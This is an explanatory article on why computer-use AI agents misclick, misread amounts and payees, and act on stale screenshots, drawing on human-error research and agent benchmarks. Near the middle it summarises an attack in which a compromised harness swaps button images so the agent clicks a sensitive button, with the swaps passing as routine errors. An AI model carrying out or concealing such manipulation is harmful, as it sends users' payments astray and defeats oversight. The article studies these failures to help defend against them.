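Reason attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Such slips are most likely in familiar places and well-practised tasks, particularly when the person is preoccupied or distracted.

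An agent has no hand to slip and doesn't get tired or worried. When it clicks the wrong place, the model has usually produced the wrong coordinates, or the harness has converted them incorrectly. Reason's general rule is that people fall back on frequent and familiar responses when they lack the information to do better. A model might do something similar by favouring patterns that were common in its training data, but similar errors don't prove a similar cause. Practice can make people more prone to slips of habit, whereas more training on an interface may make an agent's clicks more reliable.

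Unlike a person, a model has no memory of its earlier actions in a task beyond the text and images that the harness sends it. If the harness removes old screenshots to save space, the model may lose the evidence that it submitted a form. A developer can inspect exactly what the model received, which isn't possible with a nurse's memory.

The distinction between planning and execution holds up better. Choi and colleagues' experiment with extra screenshots and Anthropic's comparison of Claude models both suggest that agents' planning and clicking can improve or worsen separately, even though their errors have different origins from human ones.

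Agents are also easier to study than people. Norman refused to give percentages for his collection of slips because observers notice some errors more than others and their records are incomplete. Researchers can save every action an agent takes and run the same screenshot through a model hundreds of times.

The largest difference between people and agents may be that many copies of one model can work at once. Reason used the term "error traps" for situations that can provoke similar errors in different people. In Britain, for example, a relatively small number of railway signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger. Copies of a model are far more alike than train drivers are, so a confusing page makes them all prone to the same error, though they won't all make it every time because their outputs usually involve some randomness. If the page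 causes a wrong click on 1% of visits, 100,000 visits will produce about 1,000 wrong clicks.

This also weakens safeguards that rely on a second opinion. For very costly actions, Johnson recommends that one person start the action and another approve it. Suppose one agent chooses a click and another checks it, and each confuses the two buttons with probability p. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

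p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each agent is wrong 5% of the time (p = 5%), both are wrong 0.25% of the time when their errors are independent (ρ = 0). At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 2.6%, and at a correlation of 1 it is 5%, so the second agent adds no protection. Using a different model as the checker may reduce the correlation but won't necessarily remove it, because different models sometimes choose the same wrong element.

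Identical copies of a model also have an advantage, because an update changes every copy that receives it. PSNet objects to retraining the person who made an error because colleagues can still make it. Reason argues for redesigning the workplace on the assumption that human fallibility is fixed, whereas developers can train a model to click more accurately. But moving "Pay now" away from "Review details" would also help the other models and human users who face the same confusing page.

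## Where wrong clicks land and how often they matter

Estimating the harm from misclicks requires knowing what they hit as well as how common they are.

Zhang and colleagues examined 161,640 clicks by running ten models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 16,164 test cases from five datasets, which include desktop, mobile and web screens. They used OmniParser-v2, a program that detects icons and text in screenshots, to identify the elements on each screen besides the target.

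### What the models hit when they missed

The study sorts wrong clicks into four categories, based on whether they hit another element and whether they fall near the target. "Near" means inside a rectangle with the same centre as the target but three times its width and height. The table applies these categories to the invoice page, assuming that "Review details" is 120 pixels wide and "Pay now" starts 24 pixels to its right.

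| Category | Example of a click meant for "Review details" |
|---|---|
| Near-element | The click hits the left half of "Pay now" |
| Near-background | The click lands in the gap between the two buttons |
| Far-element | The click hits a "Log out" link at the top of the page |
| Far-background | The click lands in the empty margin of the page |

Across the ten models, an average of about 74% to 88% of wrong clicks hit another element, depending on the dataset. For individual models, the share on a single dataset ranged from 64% to 95%. Far-element errors were the largest category for every model on every dataset, which suggests that models more often pick the wrong element than narrowly miss the right one. However, "far" depends on the size of the target. For a 16-pixel checkbox, a click 25 pixels to the side counts as far.

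The median model's wrong clicks hit an element 74% to 89% of the time, depending on the dataset. If those clicks had landed at random, the median would have been 23% to 39%, so crowded screens don't explain the result. Random clicking is a weak baseline, though, because developers train these models to click elements and there is rarely a reason to click empty space.

Small errors of aim still matter. Most wrong clicks landed far from the target, but they were spread over a much larger area. For every model and dataset, wrong clicks were at least 2.7 times as dense near the target as elsewhere.

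### Why models share distractors

Different models often clicked the same wrong element. Zhang and colleagues found that, depending on the dataset, at least two models did so in 55% to 79% of the cases that at least two got wrong. At least five did so in 13% to 28% of the cases that at least five got wrong.

Some of this agreement probably arises because some of the models are related. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model in the study, GTA1-7B, was built from another, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. When these two choose the same wrong button, it is weaker evidence that the page is confusing than if two unrelated models had chosen it.

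Wang and colleagues also studied why models click the wrong element. They tested three related models on 390 steps from real web pages, changing either the page's appearance or the wording of the instruction. They describe models that confuse the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. Other models clicked the words "First Name" instead of the input field below them. When the researchers shrank the page to 70% of its size, some clicks landed on whatever now occupied the target's old position. These examples come from selected failures, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

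The instruction's wording had a much larger effect than the zoom. When the instruction named the target, the three models hit it 87% to 93% of the time. When it gave the target's position relative to another element, such as "the button above 'Email'", accuracy fell to 35% to 66%. An agent whose planning step describes buttons by their position may therefore misclick more often than one that names them.

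### What point accuracy hides

A model with higher point accuracy can still click more wrong elements. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of high-resolution screens from professional software, GUI-Libra-8B hit the target in 54.8% of cases and UI-TARS-1.5-7B in 49.7%. But GUI-Libra clicked a wrong element in 38.2% of all cases, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS. UI-TARS missed more often, but more of its misses landed on the background.

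Zhang and colleagues ranked nine models by accuracy and by how often they clicked a wrong element. A correlation of −1 would mean that a more accurate model always clicked fewer wrong elements. The correlation was −0.88 on MMBench-GUI L2, which covers six platforms, and −0.82 on OSWorld-G, but only −0.12 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Accuracy therefore predicted wrong-element clicks well on two of the test sets and barely at all on the third, though nine models is a small sample.

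Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting wrong-element clicks separately. This would bring the score closer to what users care about, but a mistaken click on "Help" would still count the same as one on "Pay now".

### Training a model to avoid distractors

Standard training gives a model the correct coordinates but no information about which wrong element it is likely to choose. Zhang and colleagues' training method, ConClick, adds that information. They collected cases where the models GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B clicked the same wrong element, then had a third model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirm that the marked target was right and the clicked element was wrong. This produced 4,292 pairs of correct and wrong elements, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples.

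During training, ConClick gives each region of the screenshot a score, S, based on how much attention the model pays to that region when it processes the instruction. One part of the training penalizes the model unless the target's score is well above the distractor's:

penalty = log(1 + e^(0.3 + S(distractor) − S(target)))

The penalty is about 0.85 when the two scores are equal and falls to about 0.17 when the target's score is 2 higher. A second penalty compares the target with the known distractor and up to three other regions that currently have high scores, so the model also trains against new distractors as they emerge.

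Zhang and colleagues applied this method mainly to Qwen3-VL-8B. They also added ReClick, a procedure that checks the model's first click before it is final. ReClick divides the screenshot into four overlapping regions and selects the two with the highest scores, plus an area around the first click. It enlarges all three and has the model choose a click in each. It then compares these clicks with the first one and favours a position that the model also rates as likely in the other views and that is close to the other candidates.

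The table shows the results. The last column is the share of misses that hit an element, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Test set | Version of the model | Misses, as a share of all clicks | Wrong-element clicks, as a share of all clicks | Share of misses that hit an element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Original | 45.3% | 33.8% | 75% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | ConClick | 34.0% | 30.3% | 89% |
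| ScreenSpot-Pro | ConClick and ReClick | 27.6% | 25.9% | 94% |
| OSWorld-G | Original | 36.7% | 29.2% | 80% |
| OSWorld-G | ConClick | 29.8% | 24.1% | 81% |
| OSWorld-G | ConClick and ReClick | 28.2% | 23.7% | 84% |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | Original | 16.3% | 14.7% | 90% |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | ConClick | 13.7% | 13.1% | 95% |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | ConClick and ReClick | 12.7% | 12.1% | 95% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, misses that landed on the background fell from 11.5% of all clicks to 1.8%, while misses that landed on the wrong element fell only from 33.8% to 25.9%. Total misses dropped by 39%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would overestimate the 24% reduction in wrong-element clicks. The remaining misses are also more likely to trigger an action, because a larger share of them land on an element.

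Much of the improvement came from ordinary training. On ScreenSpot-Pro, training on the same number of random examples, without distractors, raised accuracy from 54.7% to 59.9%, though part of that gain may reflect a change in the prompt and coordinate format. Switching to the examples selected for ConClick raised accuracy to 62.4%, and adding the two penalties raised it to 66.0%. The penalties accounted for a larger share of the reduction in wrong-element clicks from training, just over half. They also improved two other models, but only by about one percentage point on average.

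ReClick's gains depended on looking beyond the area around the first click. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 66.0% without ReClick and 72.4% with it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the two high-scoring regions and kept only the area around the first click, accuracy was 66.3%. This fits the finding that most errors are choices of the wrong element, because looking more closely at the wrong element doesn't show that the right one is elsewhere.

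Zooming in can also increase errors. ZoomClick, an earlier method that narrows the view in steps to find the target, lowered the ConClick model's accuracy on OSWorld-G from 70.2% to 65.9% and raised wrong-element clicks from 24.1% to 28.0%. Narrowing the view may remove surroundings that the model needs to tell similar elements apart.

### When a wrong click does the right thing

These figures depend on automatic labels, which have errors in both directions. Two reviewers checked OmniParser's detections on 100 screenshots and found that in 87 of them, no more than 5% of the detected elements were false. They didn't count elements OmniParser missed, and a click on one of those would wrongly count as a background click. But OmniParser also counts detected text as elements, and clicking plain text often does nothing.

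A click outside the marked target can also have the effect the user wanted. In an online shop, for example, a product's picture and title often open the same page, but a test usually marks only one of them as correct. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to review 500 wrong-element clicks, and it classified the marked target as the only correct choice in 94% of them, which leaves at most 6% as valid alternatives.

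Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, found a much higher share by carrying out the clicks in two working web applications they had set up: Gitea, which hosts software code, and Oscar, an online shop. Their software opened a page, clicked where a model had chosen and recorded what happened, while blocking any request that would change data on the server. It then compared the result with that of clicking the marked target.

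For three strong models, 18% to 21% of the clicks on Gitea that a normal test would reject had the intended result, as did 30% to 38% of those in the shop. The instructions named the text on the target, which could favour duplicates with the same text. But with the instructions reworded as ordinary requests, the overall shares were still 14% on Gitea and 35% in the shop.

The difference from Zhang and colleagues' estimate is probably due largely to the type of software. Yuan and colleagues also reviewed rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2, a public set of screenshots, and judged by eye what each click would do. They found that 6.4% would have had the intended result overall, with 14.4% on websites and about 1% on mobile and desktop software. Websites often offer several ways to do the same thing. For example, clicking a "First Name" label, which Wang and colleagues count as an error, puts the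 cursor in the right field on many web forms.

On ScreenSpot-v2, these harmless misses were also more common among the strongest models, making up 20.6% of their rejected clicks, compared with 2.9% for the smaller models. So as models improve, a larger share of their remaining misses hits elements, but more of those elements may do what the user asked.

Tests on single screenshots also can't show whether an agent would notice a wrong click and recover, because the page doesn't respond to clicks. Zhang and colleagues left out cases in which the requested element isn't on the screen, so their results don't show what a model would click then.

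A single screenshot can also make a model look more reliable than it is. When Wang and colleagues shrank pages to 70%, 15.5% of the models' results switched between hit and miss, and twice as many became wrong as became right. Changing the pages' style and button order switched 14.9% of results, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A website redesign could therefore leave an agent's accuracy about the same but make it miss a button it used to hit.

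### From misclicks to harm

A simple calculation shows how these rates could add up over a task. Suppose an agent makes 30 clicks and each has a 2% chance of being a misclick. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misclick is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^30 ≈ 45%

Most of these misclicks would do little harm. Suppose 80% of them hit an element and 5% of the elements they hit are consequential, such as buttons that pay, send or delete. The expected number of harmful misclicks per task is:

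30 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.024

That is about one harmful misclick per 42 tasks. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see one about every four days, unless a confirmation prompt or another safeguard stopped it.

Only the 80% is based on direct measurement, as it lies within Zhang and colleagues' range. The other three inputs are assumptions. The table shows how the result changes when one input is varied at a time.

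| Change to the example | Expected harmful misclicks per task |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.024 |
| 15 clicks instead of 30 | 0.012 |
| 12.7% of clicks miss, as with ConClick and ReClick on MMBench-GUI L2 | 0.15 |
| 94% of misses hit an element, as with ConClick and ReClick on ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.028 |
| 1% of the elements hit are consequential | 0.005 |
| 20% of the elements hit are consequential | 0.096 |

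A task with thirty clicks would be fairly long. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 25 steps per task, including typing and scrolling. It was limited to 50 steps and could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard.

The 2% error rate per click is far below the miss rates on grounding tests, but it is plausible for clicks made during whole tasks. Choi and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4-mini made grounding errors in 27.5% of OSWorld tasks and 70.0% of WebForge tasks. If every task took 30 clicks and errors were independent, those figures would imply error rates of about 1.1% and 3.9% per click. This is only a rough check, because the number of clicks varied and a language model labeled the errors.

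The 5% is the weakest input, because Zhang and colleagues didn't sort the elements by what they do. Yuan and colleagues' software could help, since it detects when a click would send a request to change data on the server. Some of those changes would be trivial, so a person would still have to decide which ones are consequential.

Errors probably aren't independent, since some pages are much more confusing than others. Suppose 10% of tasks have a confusing page layout, and the agent misclicks on 20% of its clicks in those tasks and never in the rest. The average error rate is still 2%, but the chance that a task includes a misclick falls from 45% to about 10%. Each affected task has six misclicks on average. The expected number of harmful misclicks per task is still 0.024 across all tasks, but it is 0.24 in the affected ones.

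Correlation also matters when many people use the same agent. If 1,000 users each run one such task, the expected total is 24 harmful misclicks whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the total will usually be close to 24. If most of the risk comes from one confusing page that all the users visit, there could be none for months and then hundreds after the website changes its layout.

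The average would change if misclicks were more common where they do the most harm. Multiplying the four numbers assumes, for example, that an agent is no more likely to misclick on a payment page than on a help page. If payment pages place small, similar buttons side by side, 0.024 is too low.

### The claim that agents miss with 56.7% of their actions

Liu and colleagues attribute a miss rate of 56.7% to OSWorld-MCP. They repeat the figure several times, once describing it as the share of actions that "target the wrong element". With that rate, the calculation would give a far worse result of 0.68 harmful misclicks per task.

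OSWorld-MCP doesn't measure where clicks land. It tests whether agents complete tasks more successfully when they can call software tools directly as well as use the screen. Jia and colleagues report three measures:

- **Task accuracy:** the share of tasks the agent completes.
- **Tool invocation rate:** the share of tasks the agent completes while using tools where they would help and avoiding them where they would not.
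- **Average completion steps:** the number of steps the agent takes per task.

The 56.7% figure appears to be the task failure rate for Claude Sonnet 4 with tools and a 50-step limit, so it does not describe computer-use agents in general. Without the tools, the model failed 59.9% of tasks. With tools and the same step limit, other systems' failure rates ranged from 50.5% for Agent-S2.5 to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-VL.

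It would also be implausible as a miss rate. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 20 steps per task in that test, so it would have missed on about 11 of them. If misses were independent, the chance of 20 steps without a miss would be about 1 in 19 million. An agent can recover from some misses, but a 43.3% success rate would be hard to explain if it missed more often than it hit. Some of the steps were direct tool calls, which don't target a position on the screen.

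Liu and colleagues use this figure to argue that an attack would be hard to notice. In the attack, a compromised harness swaps the images of two buttons in the screenshot so that the model clicks the wrong one. They say the result would look like an agent's routine errors, because agents already click the wrong target 56.7% of the time. If the true rate is closer to 2%, repeated wrong clicks on the same sensitive button would be much easier to notice. Liu and colleagues' definition of a visual confused deputy and the tests of their guardrail don't depend on the figure.

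## Misreading text, amounts and recipients

An agent can click exactly where it intends and still pay the wrong amount or the wrong supplier if it misreads $1,250.00 as $125.00 or confuses two suppliers with similar names. Point accuracy doesn't measure these errors.

### How a model reads text on a screen

Computer-use agents rely on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the usual design. Software cuts the image into small patches, and an encoder turns them into numbers. A language model then writes the text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the image and the words before it.

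Earlier words help a model read ordinary language. On a blurred food label, a model that has read "Nutrition Facts" can expect "Calories" to follow. Context helps little with an amount or an account number, because a 6 is usually as plausible as an 8. In an example from *Reasoning-OCR* (2025), a model reads a small "28.88" as "28.86". *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) points out that dictionaries and language models can't reliably correct such errors in serial numbers or banking records.

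Models can also misread text by replacing what is on the screen with something more likely. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters on pages of ordinary text and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. Some models corrected garbled words, transcribing "prbolem" as "problem", for example. GPT-5.4-mini restored the original spelling in 24% of the scrambled words it got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and two traditional text-recognition programs never did this. An agent with the same tendency might change a payee's unusual surname to a common one.

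Models can also guess wrongly when a name is cut off. If a narrow column shows "Northfield Roof…", a model can read every visible letter correctly and still complete the name wrongly. Similarly, *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test of agents on business software, reports that agents sometimes invent plausible values for form fields that should stay empty.

Models are more likely to misread small text. Tang and Shin tested models on generated eye charts, allowing one look at each chart and no zooming. Most models read at least 90% of characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels, while GPT-5 needed 6.3 pixels and GPT-4o needed 7.2. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra got only 27% right. Letters 15 pixels tall on a 3840 × 2160 screen shrink to 5 pixels in a 1280 × 720 screenshot, so small print can easily become too small to read reliably. A decimal point is much smaller than a digit and may disappear sooner.

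Even 90% accuracy is poor for a payment. If each character has the same chance p of being read correctly and errors are independent, the chance of reading all n characters correctly is pⁿ. The table applies this formula to the six digits of $1,250.00 and to a 60-character string.

| Accuracy per character | All 6 digits correct | All 60 characters correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
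| 99% | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| 95% | 73.5% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 53.1% | 0.2% |

### Operator's trouble with keys and DNA

OpenAI found this weakness when it tested Operator in January 2025. Some tasks involved API keys (long passwords for software) or Bitcoin wallet addresses. OpenAI reports that Operator almost always read these strings off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and got some characters wrong.

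In another test, Operator had to find the genome of an Ebola virus in an online archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all 10 runs but never gave the right answer, which OpenAI attributes to misread or miscounted characters. Operator could read ordinary English, though, and in a different task it correctly repeated a sentence from a DNA supplier's upload page in all 10 runs.

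The score of zero may be too low. The expected answer has 61 letters in the PDF of OpenAI's report but 60 in the web version. If OpenAI graded the runs against the longer string, a correct answer would have failed. The errors with keys and wallet addresses came from separate tests, so the broader finding doesn't depend on this one.

Those tests also suggest how much reading from a screen can lower an agent's success rate. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of runs, or 30% with more detailed instructions. GPT-4o, the model Operator is built on, scored 86% on the same task, which OpenAI had adapted to a full desktop for Operator. OpenAI says visual input held Operator back on work of this kind.

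### Wrong value, wrong row, wrong copy

An agent can misread a value, read a value correctly but from the wrong place, or change a value while copying it. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for desktop and phone systems, lists misread text among the common errors of agents that see only screenshots. It also lists entering text in the wrong field and forgetting copied values.

An agent looking at a list of invoices might read "$1,250.00" correctly but take it from the row above the one it needs, or report the subtotal instead of the total. *MERIT* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about pictures of tables, calls these mistakes locating errors and counts them separately from misread cells. *TableVista* (2026), a similar study, examined 100 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B and attributed 54% to misunderstanding the table, mainly its alignment and structure, and 12% to visual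 perception. Many table errors may therefore persist even with a sharper image.

Studies differ on whether models have more trouble finding the right row or the right column. *TABVERSE* (2026) reports that models often choose a plausible cell in the right column but the wrong row. Some models also counted the header as a row, which shifted their answers by one row. But when *ViTaB-A* (2026) asked models to identify the cells that supported an answer, they found the right row 1.3 to 2 times as often as the right column. The tasks differ, so both results may be correct.

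An agent can find and read the right passage and still copy it incorrectly. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) tested agents on clinical trial documents. Inexact copying accounted for 88.0% of the failed runs on the rules for who may join a trial. Among copies that were otherwise nearly word for word, 308 changed a number and 167 changed a comparison sign, as when "≥ 100 meters" became "> 100 meters". These agents wrote code rather than operating a screen, so the results don't show how often computer-use agents make such errors.

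Sometimes the error comes from the software that types the model's text, not from the model. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, found software that dropped accented letters and typed ">" when the model had asked for "<". With that software, the recipient "José" would be entered in a payment form as "Jos".

### How often current models misread

Even on clean pages of text, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini got 0.73% of words wrong and Gemini 3 Flash 0.35%, or about four and two words on a 600-word page. Garbled words elsewhere on the page raised GPT-5.4-mini's error rate on the normal words to 2.45%. The scoring ignored special characters, so it may not have counted a lost decimal point as an error.

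In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) tested an agent on simulated Chinese phone apps. The agent completed 87.5% of tasks when it received an exact text list of the elements on the screen, but only 43.0% when a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, produced the list from half-size screenshots. On a separate set of screenshots, the small model got about 26% of elements wrong, mostly by overlooking them. It gave the wrong text for only about 3.4% of all elements.

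In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) manually checked the 1,287 steps that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took in failed number tasks in a simulated shopping app. Only one step contained a misread or wrongly extracted value. The other failures came from reasoning.

These results are compatible. Xu and Wang deliberately chose a cheap reader that would leave a gap to study, while Feng and colleagues audited much stronger models in an interface that marked the elements on the screen, which may have helped. Also, one error in 1,287 steps isn't an error rate per number, because many steps in a shopping app don't involve numbers.

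An agent can also get a total wrong by missing some of the numbers, even if it reads the rest correctly. One of Feng and colleagues' tasks was to add up the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The correct total was $3,118.98, but every agent's answer was too low, probably because the agents stopped before reaching the end of the list.

Operator's results are therefore a poor guide to how current models read ordinary text. They may still be relevant to long random strings, which these newer agent studies don't test. The closest evidence is from Lee and colleagues, who had Qwen3-VL-4B read single highlighted words. It copied 96.4% of normal words exactly, 76.2% of words made of random letters and 62.8% of words with look-alike letters swapped in. Stronger models probably do better, but even 99% accuracy per character would put at least one error in almost half of all 60-character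 strings.

Rare errors can also be expensive. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, includes a case in which an agent misread a detail on the screen and placed an order it couldn't reverse.

### Confirmation prompts that repeat the error

Suppose the user has set a $500 limit, and the agent misreads an invoice for $1,250.00 as $125.00. Before it clicks "Pay now", it asks, "Shall I pay this invoice for $125.00?" The user agrees, and the site charges $1,250.00. Asking the user did not catch the error because the agent used the same misread amount in its question and in its decision to pay.

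If the harness takes the amount from the page's text instead, the prompt shows $1,250.00 and the user can see it is over the limit.

The source of the value matters even more when the agent types the amount itself. Suppose it misplaces the decimal point in the other direction and enters $12,500.00 in a bank's payment form for a $1,250.00 invoice. A prompt that shows the value in the form will accurately display $12,500.00, but this repeats the agent's mistake. The user needs to see the invoice total next to it to catch the $11,250.00 overpayment before approving it.

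The same problem occurs with payees. Suppose the invoice is from Northfield Roofing, and the bank's payee list also includes Northfield Roofing Supplies. The column is narrow, so both appear as "Northfield Roof…", and the agent picks the wrong one.

| Error | Prompt based on the agent's reading | Prompt based on the pages |
|---|---|---|
| Reads $1,250.00 as $125.00 on the invoice page | "Pay $125.00?" | "Amount due: $1,250.00. Your limit: $500.00." |
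| Enters $12,500.00 in the bank's form | "Pay the invoice for $12,500.00?" | "Invoice: $1,250.00. Payment: $12,500.00." |
| Selects the wrong payee | "Pay Northfield Roofing?" | "Invoice from: Northfield Roofing. Payee: Northfield Roofing Supplies." |

In OpenAI's examples, Operator asks for confirmation in its own words. For instance, it says "I've drafted the email to" a named person and asks whether to send it. If Operator has confused two contacts, as it may have done when it emailed the wrong recipient in OpenAI's tests, the prompt could name the person the user expects while the email is addressed to someone else. Each example includes a screenshot, so an attentive user could spot the mismatch. But OpenAI's test of the prompts measured how often Operator asked when it should have, not whether the details in its questions were right.

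Better prompts still rely on users to read them. Johnson's warning about people who confirm automatically applies to both columns of the table.

### Remedies and their limits

An agent that copies and pastes text doesn't have to read it, so this method suits keys, wallet addresses and account numbers. OpenAI also mentions sending a program's output straight to a file. But when copying and pasting, the agent still has to select the right text and paste it in the right place. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports that agents asked to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript often select extra characters. An agent can also copy the wrong value by selecting the wrong row. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), an agent that meant to move data from Excel to Word pasted it back into the Excel sheet because the wrong window was active.

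Reading a value from the DOM or the accessibility tree is also exact, and it can reveal a full name that the screen cuts off. Xu and Wang's results show that a text list can greatly help an agent that reads screen text poorly, but they also note that a page's code can be very long or unavailable. A scanned invoice is a picture, so the agent or another program has to read it visually. Even with perfect text, the software has to find the right field, since a page may contain several amounts.

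Reading back means checking a field after typing in it. If the harness compares the field's value with the text the model asked it to type, it can catch the swapped signs and missing accents that *cua-speedrun* describes. It can't catch a misread invoice, because an agent that misreads the amount as $12,500.00 will also expect to find $12,500.00 in the form.

Rereading the invoice may not help either. Xu and Wang found that when their reader got an element wrong in one run, it repeated the error in another run 73.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% if errors had been independent. When it misread the same text twice, it produced the same wrong text 98.9% of the time. A larger model from the same family repeated its errors at a similar rate. Feng and colleagues checked their agents' readings by hand because they didn't trust a model that misreads text to judge another model's reading.

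A useful second reading therefore needs a different source, such as the page's text or a traditional text-recognition program. On Lee and colleagues' altered English pages, the two traditional programs' error rates rose by less than 0.8 percentage points, while those of general-purpose models rose by up to 6.9. International bank account numbers, unlike amounts, also include two check digits, which let a payment form detect almost any single misread character.

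Training can make the reader more accurate. Xu and Wang trained theirs on about 2,000 screenshots paired with the correct text, which cut its element errors from 25.6% to 1.6% and raised the agent's success rate from 43.0% to 80.9%. When they left an app out of the training, the reader still made fewer errors on that app, but task success did not measurably improve.

The user's instruction is another independent source to check against. If the user writes "Pay Northfield Roofing $1,250.00", the harness can compare the name and amount with those in the payment form and stop if either differs. An instruction such as "Pay this month's invoice" contains no name or amount to compare. A $500 spending limit helps only if the harness applies it to the real amount, because the misread $125.00 is under the limit.

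The harness should keep track of these conditions, rather than the model. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out commands for blind users, 22.4% of partly completed attempts failed to meet one or more of the user's requirements. For example, agents told to change a font to Arial and its size to 14 sometimes changed the font but not the size. An agent that drops a payment limit in the same way won't check the amount against it, even if it has read the invoice correctly.

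## Clicking on a screen that has since changed

An accurate click can still hit the wrong button if the screenshot is out of date. Suppose the invoice page also has a "Back" button to the left of "Review details". If "Back" disappears while the model is processing the screenshot, the other two buttons shift left, and the agent clicks "Pay now" where "Review details" used to be.

Ordinary websites change like this all the time. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area a user wants to click. A click chosen before the advertisement appeared opens the advertiser's page instead. Lists also move, so when a new email arrives at the top of an inbox, a click aimed at the third message opens what used to be the second.

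Sometimes the layout stays the same but a value changes. In one of Jiang and colleagues' test cases, the user wants a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 between the agent's decision and its click. In another, a one-time login code expires before the agent submits it.

Clicking by reference instead of by coordinates protects against only some of these changes. Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. The three agents that select elements through the page's structure resisted every layout change, while the seven that click at coordinates failed on all of them. But all ten failed when a price or another value changed and when a code expired. The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to happen while the agent was planning, so the results don't measure how often agents encounter such changes.

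### How long the screen has to change

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, published in April 2026, Xu measured the time between capturing a screenshot and sending the resulting click or keystroke. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted ten OSWorld tasks that involved managing files, using a terminal and browsing the web. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

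Ten tasks is a small sample, and the delay depends on the model, the connection and the difficulty of the step. On a simple checkout page, the same model averaged 4.06 seconds, while one run with Qwen3.6-plus took 35.2 seconds. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster median responses, from 0.57 to 0.73 seconds, in a test where the agent only had to press one of three keys.

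When a model requests several actions from one screenshot, the delay is even longer for the later actions, and the earlier ones may have changed the page.

### Four events and four failures

A single figure for the delay doesn't show where an action went wrong. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, therefore track four events:

- **Environment change (E):** something relevant to the task changes on the screen.
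- **Observation (O):** a view of the screen becomes available to the agent.
- **Decision (D):** the agent commits to an action and can no longer alter it.
- **Receipt (A):** the application receives the action.

The order of these events defines four failures. The table applies them to the invoice page.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Relevant information disappears before the agent observes it | A "possible duplicate" warning appears and vanishes between two screenshots | Watching the screen continuously |
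| Stale | The agent uses an old observation although a newer one is available before it commits | The buttons move while the model is thinking, and the harness has a new screenshot, but the click still uses the old position | Letting new information alter a pending action |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives | The buttons move just after the harness sends the click | Delivering the action faster |
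| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The agent clicks "Cancel payment" after the time limit for cancelling | Responding faster |

The usual, broader sense of a stale screenshot covers both the stale and the invalidated cases here.

Chen and Wang illustrate the difference with two runs in which an agent tried to click a notification. Both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation they relied on, and both failed. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so faster delivery could have made the click succeed. In the second, the notification disappeared before the agent committed, but the agent's latest view still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent view to know that the notification had gone.

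The four failures also carry different risks. A late click often does nothing because the button is gone, although it may hit whatever was underneath. Stale and invalidated clicks are more likely to do something the user didn't want, since another element may now be where the target was.

### When the screen doesn't wait

Many tests of computer-use agents hide these failures because they use saved screenshots, or because they don't penalize an action for arriving late. Chen and Wang built a set of test tasks called ChronotopeGym to expose them. It runs each task under three conditions:

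- **Paused:** The task stands still while the agent decides.
- **Replay:** The agent sees the screen change, but an action that was right for the first view still counts as correct.
- **Live:** The agent sees the same changes at the same times, and its action must be right when the application receives it.

If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing images caused the drop. A drop from Replay to Live is caused by the task changing while the agent was responding.

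One agent that uses separate models for planning and locating targets succeeded in 96% of Replay trials but only 29% of Live trials. It could evidently work out the right action from a changing screen, so most of its Live failures came from timing.

Being too slow explains some of these failures. In one task, a notification stayed up for 4 seconds, and an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond. The agent succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and in none of the Live ones. But its success rate also fell from 100% to 0% on two tasks where it met the deadline. In one, it had to click a moving balloon but clicked where the balloon had been. In the other, it had to follow a simulated trading signal, which switched from "buy" to "sell" or the reverse before the agent's order arrived.

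### Keeping, restarting or updating a pending click

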